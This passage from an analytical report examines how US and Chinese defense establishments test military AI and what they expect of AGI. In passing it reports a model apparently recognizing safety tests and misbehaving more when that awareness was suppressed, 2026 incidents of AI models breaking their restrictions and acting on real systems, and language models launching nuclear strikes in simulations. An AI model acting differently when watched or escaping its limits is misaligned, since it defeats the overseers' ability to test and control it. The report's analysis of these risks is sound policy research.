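| Programs pass "go" or "no-go" points tied to technical maturity | Work pauses, or continues at risk, while officials decide |
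| Independent reviewers and opposing teams examine the program early and repeatedly | Reviewers need time, data and often security clearances |
| Spending grows only as prototypes succeed | Factories start later, so large numbers arrive later even if the weapon works |

Lin's other main recommendation, which could save time, is to run many small experiments in which units adapt equipment to their own needs. American soldiers in Vietnam did this when they bolted scrap armor and machine guns onto trucks to protect convoys. Lin estimates that such local work gets less than 1% of the $384.3 billion the Pentagon had for buying and developing equipment in fiscal 2026. Such work suits items that cost at most a thousandth as much as a ship, but other units benefit from an experiment only if somebody collects the results.

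### Who can test military AI

The Pentagon has sharply cut the operational test office just as it adopts more AI. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though the number was back up to 45 by September. Military Times (2025) quotes him as saying the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

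The damage was a little smaller than that drop suggests, because some programs had finished testing or ended. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff were covering more programs, some in fields they did not know. The auditors found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. The reorganization also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although it created new units for cyber and space.

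In August 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website. An official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The worry is plausible, since AI is good at that sort of work, but a capable adversary probably already has copies of the old reports. The removal mostly hurts outsiders who want to know how often new weapons perform worse than expected.

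AI is also unusually hard to test. Engineers can trace the rules in ordinary software, but a modern AI model learns its behavior from data, and nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will do in a new situation. In one test Lin describes, an experimental program had learned to recognize missiles from images of a single missile taken at a slant. When it was shown several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, and it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

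Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated that it might be in a test in more than 80% of runs of some safety tests, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When the developer, Anthropic, suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. If an unsafe model passes a test 90% of the time because it recognizes the test, and a safe model passes 95% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which makes it weaker evidence than a favorable report from the office that nearly always announces success.

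The Pentagon has an office for "responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that an October 2026 audit found the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that was supposed to share lessons between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so the services had one less way to learn from each other's local experiments.

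The Pentagon's capacity to test AI extends beyond three people. The audit itself, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the services and agencies do most of the work, and counts 378 uses of AI across the department. But the work is uneven. The auditors asked ten organizations about one use each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said their system had no requirements matching the responsible-AI principles. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Ten uses are too few to represent all 378, but they show that the gaps exist.

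The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. But the audit, as quoted by the small news site Bot Mutiny in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), described the parent office as "unlikely to fill vacant positions" while it reorganized. An earlier GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon work out who belongs to its AI workforce, is also still open. The parent office is now the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's website named only two of its leaders as of November.

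AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces a law in which Congress requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. A team from across the department must finish the framework by June 2027, and the defense secretary must use it to assess all major AI systems by January 2028.

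The timetable is slow, given that companies release new leading models several times a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law leaves important terms undefined and counts a system as major only if at least 500 people use it each year. A powerful model that plans cyber operations for 40 specialists could escape assessment under that rule. The law also puts the Pentagon's chief AI officer in charge of the team, and the same officer is responsible for getting the department to adopt AI. Congress tried to avoid this conflict of interest when it created the operational test office.

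### The case for moving faster

The department thinks excessive caution is the more dangerous mistake. Its January 2026 AI strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. In November 2025, Hegseth had applied the same reasoning to weapons in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

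There are good reasons for this. China is adopting AI too, and a force that waits for complete assurance may fight with worse tools. In 2007 the Pentagon rushed thousands of mine-resistant trucks to Iraq before testers had finished evaluating them, because soldiers were dying in vehicles known to be inadequate. Tests also go out of date. The Pentagon's testers were right about Excalibur in 2014, but their findings were no help against Russian jammers, and the department may replace an AI model before a year-long evaluation of it is finished.

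Whether to wait for a test depends on how often new systems are faulty and how much harm the faults do. Suppose 30 of every 100 new systems have a serious fault, and a six-month test catches 80% of those. Testing all 100 would stop 24 faulty systems and delay 70 sound ones. The test is worth doing if fielding a faulty system does more than about three times as much harm as going without a sound one for six months. The harm is probably that large for a program that picks targets, but probably not for one that searches policy documents. During a war, waiting could do much more harm.

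The strategy's sentence about risk applies one judgment to all of these systems. The department could judge each kind of system separately if it knew how often each one fails, but it has reduced the number of testers, who would be its main source of that information.

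## What American defense officials expect of AGI

The Pentagon favors speed because its leaders expect a great deal of AI, but it is harder to tell whether they expect AGI. In 2017, scientists advising the Pentagon saw no sign that AGI was coming. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, and in November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programs.

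### The scientists' view in 2017

JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who study technical questions for the US government, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for the Pentagon's research office. The scientists described AGI as a small field trying to build machines that could do any task a human might do, and thought it got far more attention than its results deserved. They wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed". The Pentagon was then counting on AI for an advantage over its strongest rivals, for example through weapons that react faster than people can, but its plans for this did not depend on AGI.

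Much of this was reasonable. The scientists' statement that they saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI applied only to 2017, and they did not predict when AGI would arrive. They also knew that people misjudge which tasks require general intelligence. In 1997, a *New York Times* article suggested that a computer able to beat a human champion at the board game Go would show that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. In 2016, a program that could do little else beat a human champion.

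Their worst mistake was to think that the successes of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, might affect AGI "only modestly". Later that year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the deep-learning design behind today's general-purpose models. In the same study, the scientists were far too optimistic about self-driving cars, which they judged policy was holding back more than technology was. They allowed, however, that with enough data on human behavior, a deep-learning system might one day plausibly discuss whether a passer-by in a picture was about to tip a street musician.

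All of JASON's briefings for the study were unclassified, and most came from academics. The report is so good evidence of what computer scientists believed in 2017, but only indirect evidence of what officers believed.

### Wonder weapons and a planning committee

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible enough to plan for. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers.

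One of Mitre's five problems was the sudden arrival of a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. His example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate through its own networks. The other four were shifts in power between states that adopt AGI well and those that do not, amateurs learning to make dangerous weapons, AI systems acting beyond human control, and instability caused by the race itself. RAND also runs crisis exercises about AGI, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. Mitre gave no date or probability, and people can sensibly plan for events they consider unlikely.

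Congress then required such planning from the steering committee described earlier. The U.S. Senate (2025) bill had named the committee after AGI. The final law called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties, so the change was mostly in the name. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition of AGI to explain the provision.

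Under the law, as U.S. Congress wrote it, the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officer of each service, the department's chief financial officer and its AI chief. Besides studying where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, they must:

- write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach AGI;
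- assess how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them;
- develop defenses against an adversary's use of AGI.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The law's requirements expire at the end of 2027.

The Pentagon was supposed to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing on its plans. He wanted the committee to study whether AI could improve itself so quickly that one country gained a lasting lead, and he asked how well the United States could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centers (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

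There appears to be no public announcement that the committee exists or has met. It could be working quietly, since the law requires no publicity before the report. But on May 14 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who is a member by law, gave a House subcommittee a long account of his work, and his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. In June an amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to his office's activities, so at least its sponsor thought the department should be doing more.

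The law, the letter and the amendment are good evidence that some legislators take AGI seriously, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon does, because it did not choose the assignment.

### The AI strategy and the new name

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted its AI strategy on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In the strategy memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth predicted that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and told the whole department to become "AI-first". He ordered seven projects, including new ways to fight with AI, software agents that help plan campaigns and strikes, and GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to the department's three million people. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

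The unclassified strategy never mentions AGI, although it has a classified annex that might. Hegseth told officials to redesign their work as if "current AI technology" had existed from the start, so his plan is mainly to use the AI that companies already sell. His clearest belief is that military AI is a race that the faster side will win.

Hegseth also gave officers a reason to report that they are using AI and that it is helping, whatever they believe. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, and usage figures will help decide which AI projects get money. Later officials should treat such reports as skeptically as those from the testing office that nearly always announces success.

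The office's new name applies President Trump's new label for AI, which he ordered all federal agencies to use in September, so the name alone doesn't show that defense officials now expect much more of the technology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) does quote Stanley promising to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported the order alongside an agreement with AI companies. Vincent notes that the change of term marks no new technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations as they were. Some experts consider the label more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

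The office would have had to change its name whether or not anyone in it expected superintelligence, so the new name is very weak evidence of what Pentagon officials believe. But an officer who later sees "super intelligence" on a program that summarizes documents may trust the program too much, or may stop paying attention when someone uses the phrase in its original sense.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

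The most detailed evidence of what individuals expect comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and 47% of that group, or only about 45 people, had served in the Defense Department. Many of the others had worked in diplomacy, the White House or intelligence.

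IST defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", which is stricter than definitions that say "most". It defined superintelligence as significantly surpassing people in all domains.

| Question | Typical answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | 2032 (median best guess) | 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | 2038 (median) | 20 people said never |
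| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 33% (median) | Middle half of answers: 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | Most answered below 10% | 26% answered 10% or more |

The question about control probably measured several beliefs at once. "Outside human control" could mean that one AI agent escapes its restrictions for an afternoon, which is close to certain within ten years, or that people permanently lose control of powerful systems. That might explain why answers clustered at both ends of the scale. The milder kind was reported in July and August 2026, just after the survey closed, when several organizations disclosed that AI models had broken through their restrictions and acted against real computer systems. Permanent loss of control needs a separate forecast.

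Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stress that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so this is about 34 people. The figure includes 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, some of whom may have considered the risk slightly below their limit. The share who clearly thought the risk was too high was 45%.

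Respondents agreed more about military uses. Most saw cyber defense (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%) as leading opportunities. The most common worry was that AI would make operations too fast for commanders to follow, and 62% listed this among their three main concerns. Nearly everyone (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems on its own. Support was much weaker for limits on lethal weapons, where armed forces already see a practical use for autonomy. Only 56% would forbid these weapons from acting without human authorization.

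These percentages describe only the respondents and cannot be generalized to the whole national security community. IST recruited through its professional contacts and people they suggested, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already thought AI was important. IST also had support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which advised on the questions, and IST published its methods in detail. This gives some reason to trust how IST asked the questions, but it does not make the sample more representative.

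In the survey, 63% of respondents expected AGI by 2032, but nonresponse alone could account for that majority. If only 40% of the 239 people who did not take part agreed, the figure for everyone IST invited would be about 47%. The respondents' dates are close to those of public forecasters, which IST takes as a sign that different groups are reaching the same view. But officials can read those forecasts, so some of the agreement may come from repeating them.

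### What senior figures told OpenAI

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) took a less structured approach in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They interviewed senior figures and thank 18 of them by name, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories and OpenAI's chief economist. They published no common questionnaire or tally, so readers can't tell how many of the 18 held a particular view.

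None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the future of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI center, blamed "massive uncertainty". He said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". The interviews suggest some caution about the survey's precise dates, because someone who tells an interviewer that the future is unknowable may still write "2032" when asked for a year. The interviews and the survey are also not entirely separate, since Shanahan co-wrote the survey's foreword.

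Many interviewees thought the main question was whether armed forces could absorb the technology. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared the military to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon, so it benefits if officials decide they are adopting AI too slowly. It also benefits from the paper's conclusion that governments need more information from AI companies.

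However, people in the IST survey made much the same complaint about adoption, blaming a shortage of skilled staff, data that different systems cannot share, and slow purchasing. IST's supporter wants limits on AI development and OpenAI wants customers, so bias is less likely to explain a finding they share.

Officers writing in professional journals can also be more concerned with adopting AI than with AGI. Colonel Joshua Glonek's "The Coming Military AI Revolution", published in the US Army's *Military Review* in 2024, focuses on faster analysis, faster decisions and autonomous weapons. One article doesn't show what officers in general believe, and those who expect stranger developments may prefer not to publish that view under their own names.

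### Weapon, tool or hazard

American expectations of AGI fall into three broad camps, although one person can belong to more than one. Mitre's testimony contains all three.

Some people see AGI as a decisive weapon. Their best argument is that a small lead could become very large if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, perhaps enough to find the submarines that carry much of America's nuclear force. A six-month lead over a rival would then be worth five years of progress at the old rate. Software also spreads quickly within a country that has the computers to run it, whereas a new bomber takes years to build in quantity.

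But a cyberattack that prevented the victim from retaliating through computer networks could still leave its nuclear missiles working. It would also be as hard to rehearse as any other cyberattack. The camp's argument is strongest if AGI produces several such advantages at once and the leader can test them in secret.

Others expect AGI to be a general tool whose value depends on how well militaries adopt it. Mitre noted that in the history of military innovation, using a technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it. Stanley's account of Project Maven illustrates this. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find threats in drone video. The software could sort through the video, but analysts were still working with PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. The project made more progress once engineers sat with the analysts and redesigned how they worked.

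The weak point in this argument is that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. An AGI might rewrite old software, clean up data and train staff, which would remove some of the obstacles Danzig had in mind. It still could not give itself a security clearance or persuade a general to give up a headquarters, so adoption would probably be faster but not instant.

A third group sees AGI as a hazard to the country that builds it, even if no enemy acts. If the system has the wrong goals, that country is the first to give it access to networks, and may have skipped tests to win the race. The incidents of 2026 make this argument more credible than it was when JASON wrote, because they show models breaking limits in practice. They do not show that a model would seek lasting power or that people could not stop it. The group's best argument is how much harm a failure could do, since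 nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely one is.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how quickly AI's abilities will grow compared with how quickly organizations can test and adopt them. If progress is gradual, adoption will matter most. A sudden jump in abilities would leave less time to respond, making both a decisive weapon and a loss of control more likely.

### Where the effort goes

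The Pentagon mostly behaves as if AI is a tool that it needs to adopt faster. Stanley told Congress that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users, and people across the department had deployed more than 60,000 software agents. Billions of dollars were going to uncrewed systems. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had set deadlines for organizing a new command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

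Stanley thought the campaign had settled whether the technology works. But the numbers of targets and users measure how much people use AI, not whether they chose the right targets or did their jobs better. He also wrote that AI had cut targeting time from days to seconds, and elsewhere in the statement from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but neither figure measures AI's effect on the war.

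One plan looks more like preparation for AGI. The department wants national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips each, where it could train very large models on classified data. Centers of that size are substantial for a government, but private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, by Stanley's figures. He argued that the Pentagon should use their work instead of trying to outspend them.

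The lack of a large Pentagon program to build AGI is therefore weak evidence of what officials expect. An official who was sure AGI would arrive in 2032 could sensibly let companies pay for it. The IST respondents also include many former officials, who no longer control a budget, so their forecasts and the department's spending partly reflect the views of different people.

It is harder to explain why officials who believe AGI is near would neglect cheap preparations. Oliverio reported that the department has left most posts in its responsible-AI office empty. The department has also cut its operational testers. The steering committee would cost almost nothing, because nearly all its required members already work in the Pentagon and need to meet only four times a year. If the members have not met, they probably either do not expect AGI soon or have not made time for it.

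## What the Chinese military expects of AGI

It is hard to say what American officials expect of AGI, even though they testify in public, answer surveys and must report to Congress. It is probably harder to say what officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect, because they do very little of this where foreigners can see it.

The PLA is made up of China's main armed forces, including the navy and air force, and serves the Communist Party rather than the state. Party leader Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and political officers share authority with commanders. Officers therefore can't easily contradict the Party when they publish opinions about AI.

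### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization equips forces with tanks, trucks and other machines. Informatization adds sensors, networks and guided weapons, and became urgent for China after the 1991 Gulf War. Intelligentization means using AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up the third stage, although it had not finished the first two.

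Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that its definitions are deliberately vague. Chinese defense writers expect AI to find targets faster, help commanders decide, coordinate swarms of drones and gradually take people off the battlefield. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. That prospect would understandably appeal to a military that started behind, because a new kind of war could make its rival's older advantages matter less.

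None of this requires AGI. An army could have drone swarms and faster targeting with AI that does only those jobs, so an officer's enthusiasm for intelligentized warfare is poor evidence that the officer expects machines to match people at most intellectual work.

### What outsiders can read

| Source | Who stands behind it | What it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| Party speeches and defense white papers | The top leadership | Official goals, in general terms |
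| *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Senior Party editors | Ideas the Party is willing to be associated with |
| *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper | Editors who check articles against Party and military positions | What officers may discuss |
| Journal articles by officers and engineers | The authors, within the limits of censorship | Technical problems and professional debate |
| Procurement notices | Units that want to buy something | Near-term needs, except secret ones |

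The most authoritative sources tend to be the least specific. Procurement notices are the hardest to write for show, because a supplier has to act on them, but an order doesn't prove that the equipment works.

China has published nothing like the American estimates of Soviet missiles, which included numbers, dates and dissenting views. If the PLA has such an estimate for AGI, it is secret, and people who write public articles may never have seen it. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats an author's recommendation that China develop something as a hint that China lacks it. This inference is sensible, though some authors may have made such recommendations only to get research money.

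### The PLA Daily article

On January 21, 2025, *PLA Daily* gave a full page to "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest technology. Rong and Hu almost certainly mean AGI, because they spell the term out once and then use the English letters "AGI", and an editor's note defines AGI as human-level intelligence.

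Rong and Hu conclude that AGI will disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did. In AGI's case, they reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons and may disappoint people as cyber weapons did, chiefly because AGI would speed up science and technology as a whole. Pruet and colleagues used the same argument when they imagined faster progress in undersea sensing. Rong and Hu also expect AGI to give autonomous weapons enough speed and numbers to make attacking easier than defending.

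Most of the article is about dangers. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better information might prevent some wars. Rong and Hu accept this but think AGI could also make leaders overconfident, and that its unpredictability would create a new "artificial intelligence fog". If attackers have the advantage, the best defense becomes striking first, which makes war more likely. Countries that are behind may send immature weapons into battle. Because nobody has practical experience of AGI, countries could easily overestimate an adversary's AGI.

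Chinese military writers think AGI would deter an enemy much less if it couldn't fire weapons on its own authority, but giving it that authority would let machines decide who lives. They also doubt that people could control an AGI that surpassed them, citing the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. Another danger they see is that AI could use language and faked images to weaken a population's will to fight before any shooting starts.

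In their view, the purpose of war would still be to make an enemy submit. Uncertainty would remain, and the outcome would still depend on "human nature", by which they mean culture, history, behavior and values. They say AGI can analyze theories of war but is fundamentally incapable of grasping war in practice, so people must stay in control. This claim is the weakest part of the article, because they don't explain why an AGI that matches human intelligence could not learn what a human general learns.

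Their evidence is also mostly foreign and public. Besides Blainey and Hinton, they cite the popular historian Yuval Noah Harari and an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, but the researchers were from Stanford and elsewhere and had posted it on a website that Cornell hosts. The finding is real, but the error suggests that they were working from press reports. The article is therefore good evidence of which ideas were circulating at the National Defense University, but poor evidence that the PLA had learned anything from its own tests.

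Rong and Hu give no date or probability, so nobody can score their forecast. In an editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang leans towards patience. Ye cites Amara's law, as Lin did, and observes that AI researchers who think they have come 90% of the way tend to find they have barely passed 10%. Rong and Hu nevertheless want the PLA to prepare now. They end by urging it to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

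No visible debate followed. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and connecting AI to command systems. Officers may have lost interest in AGI, or the discussion may have moved into classified papers. The article shows that by early 2025 a senior military thinker could tell officers that AGI might escape human control, but not how many of them agreed.

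### Doubts about data, reliability and command

Bresnick gives a better idea of ordinary professional opinion just before the current generation of AI. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these and defense industry researchers 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Bresnick said on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security publication, that people in China worry the gap may be widening, though they hope to leap ahead in the longer term.

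Chinese military writers worried a great deal about data. Writers at a naval academy complained that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has few combat records for training AI systems, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even records from a real battle might be misleading, because deception and confusion make sensor data hard to label correctly.

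The authors also distrusted the software. They wrote that nobody could explain how neural networks reach their answers, that systems trained on too little data fail in new conditions, and that an enemy can fool them with altered inputs. Some feared that losing control of an AI system could escalate a conflict, and one article warned of the risks of using AI in nuclear command or early warning. They still mostly favored building the systems, which they saw as China's best chance of winning a future war.

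Nearly all the articles appeared before ChatGPT, and their claim that AI struggles to reason or handle abstract concepts no longer holds. Their complaint about combat data has held up better, because more capable language models still lack data on how Chinese radars behave under attack.

Bresnick suggests in *China bets big on military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit its use of AI decision aids. A system that recommends an action in seconds is not much use to an officer who must wait an hour for permission. But leaders who don't trust their subordinates might value AI because it would let them watch and direct more of the force themselves. These leaders would have more reason to object to an AGI that acted on its own judgment.

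More recent evidence suggests faster progress. Shimabukuro (2026), in a summary written with the AI tool Perplexity, describes a March 2026 article by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, which argues that the PLA is now turning its ambitions into working capabilities. The article draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Bresnick is more impressed here than he was in 2024, when he listed roadblocks, but his sources may partly explain the change. In 2024 he used journal articles, in which engineers write about problems they want solved, whereas requests for proposals describe what the military hopes to buy.

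The PLA's purchases provide more evidence of its interest in narrow uses of AI than of its views on AGI. An earlier CSET study of 343 equipment contracts, described in CNAS (2024), found seven main areas of interest, including autonomous vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare and automated target recognition. CNAS added that there was little public information about AI systems in service. This evidence suggests that the PLA, like the Pentagon, mostly treats AI as a tool it needs to adopt faster.

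### The Qiushi essay

The strongest official Chinese warning about advanced AI came from the Party, not the PLA. It appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The essay's account of security risks starts with deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, then turns to war, where AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan wrote that, more alarming still, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

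jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers, however, may see it as the journal's own view and no change of policy, and some in China take the key phrase in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". Eleven days later Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning word for word in an extract on the journal's website. The repetition is not independent evidence, but it does suggest that the editors had no second thoughts.

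The author had diplomatic reasons to stress shared danger. The essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. In it, the author promotes a new international AI organization based in Shanghai and complains that certain countries use export controls to split the AI industry. But deepfakes and attacks on power grids would have been enough to argue for cooperation, so the author's choice to mention human survival as well is some evidence of real concern within the Party.

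The essay is weak evidence about the PLA. 青原 never mentions the PLA or calls for slower development, and the proposed remedies begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Officers answer to the Party, so they can now repeat its warning safely. A *PLA Daily* article that did so in 2027 would therefore reveal less about its author's views than Rong and Hu's article did.

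Other parts of the government stress different dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's six main risks, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen put social stability first and did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). These priorities are not surprising for a minister whose job is to protect the regime. But the government's AI safety framework does warn that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

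### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Foreign analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI first or would rather spread existing AI through industry and the armed forces.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argues that China is racing toward AGI. It relies partly on a speech from about seven years earlier in which Xi called for China to lead in AI theory and control key technologies. Jamestown argues that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". This inference is risky because almost any ambitious statement about AI could be read the same way. When the term does appear in Chinese documents, it often seems to mean general-purpose AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* also described a Chinese "push toward AGI", and added that the United States lacked the means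 to follow it in enough detail.

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy serves long-term development. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national priority. A government plan of August 2025 instead set targets for AI adoption of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment also described China as "driving AI adoption at scale", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

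Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* credits China's policy of military-civil fusion with speeding the flow of civilian AI to the PLA, so what these companies learn could reach the armed forces quickly.

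The case against a race is stronger on what China's leadership has announced than on what it wants, because China is short of advanced chips, and a government that wanted AGI but lacked the chips might well promote AI adoption in the meantime. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen model team said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. If an adoption plan is 80% likely when Beijing wants to reach AGI first and 95% likely when it does not, seeing the plan should lower the estimated probability that Beijing wants to reach AGI first only from 50% to about 46%.

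Better evidence would come from choices that the two explanations predict differently. If the chip shortage eases, one such choice will be whether to use new chips for a few very large training runs or for serving customers. Counts of chips and power wouldn't show how the chips were used. Another choice is how much to keep secret. A government that saw AGI as a decisive weapon would probably stop its best laboratories from publishing their models for anyone to download, and leading researchers might disappear from conferences. A Party document that set a date for AGI, using a term that can't mean general-purpose AI, would also be strong evidence.

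The most useful evidence of what the PLA expects of AGI would be a large computing center under military control that trains general models, or orders for one. In 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led Chinese AGI effort, but he acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector.

CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes the American and Chinese strategies as dramatically different, but China could gain from AGI even if it isn't racing to build it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examines how either government might gain or lose power as the technology develops. If adopting AGI matters more than inventing it, a PLA that had spent years digitizing its records and connecting its sensors might make good use of an AGI that someone else built first.

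## How far the historical errors apply to AGI

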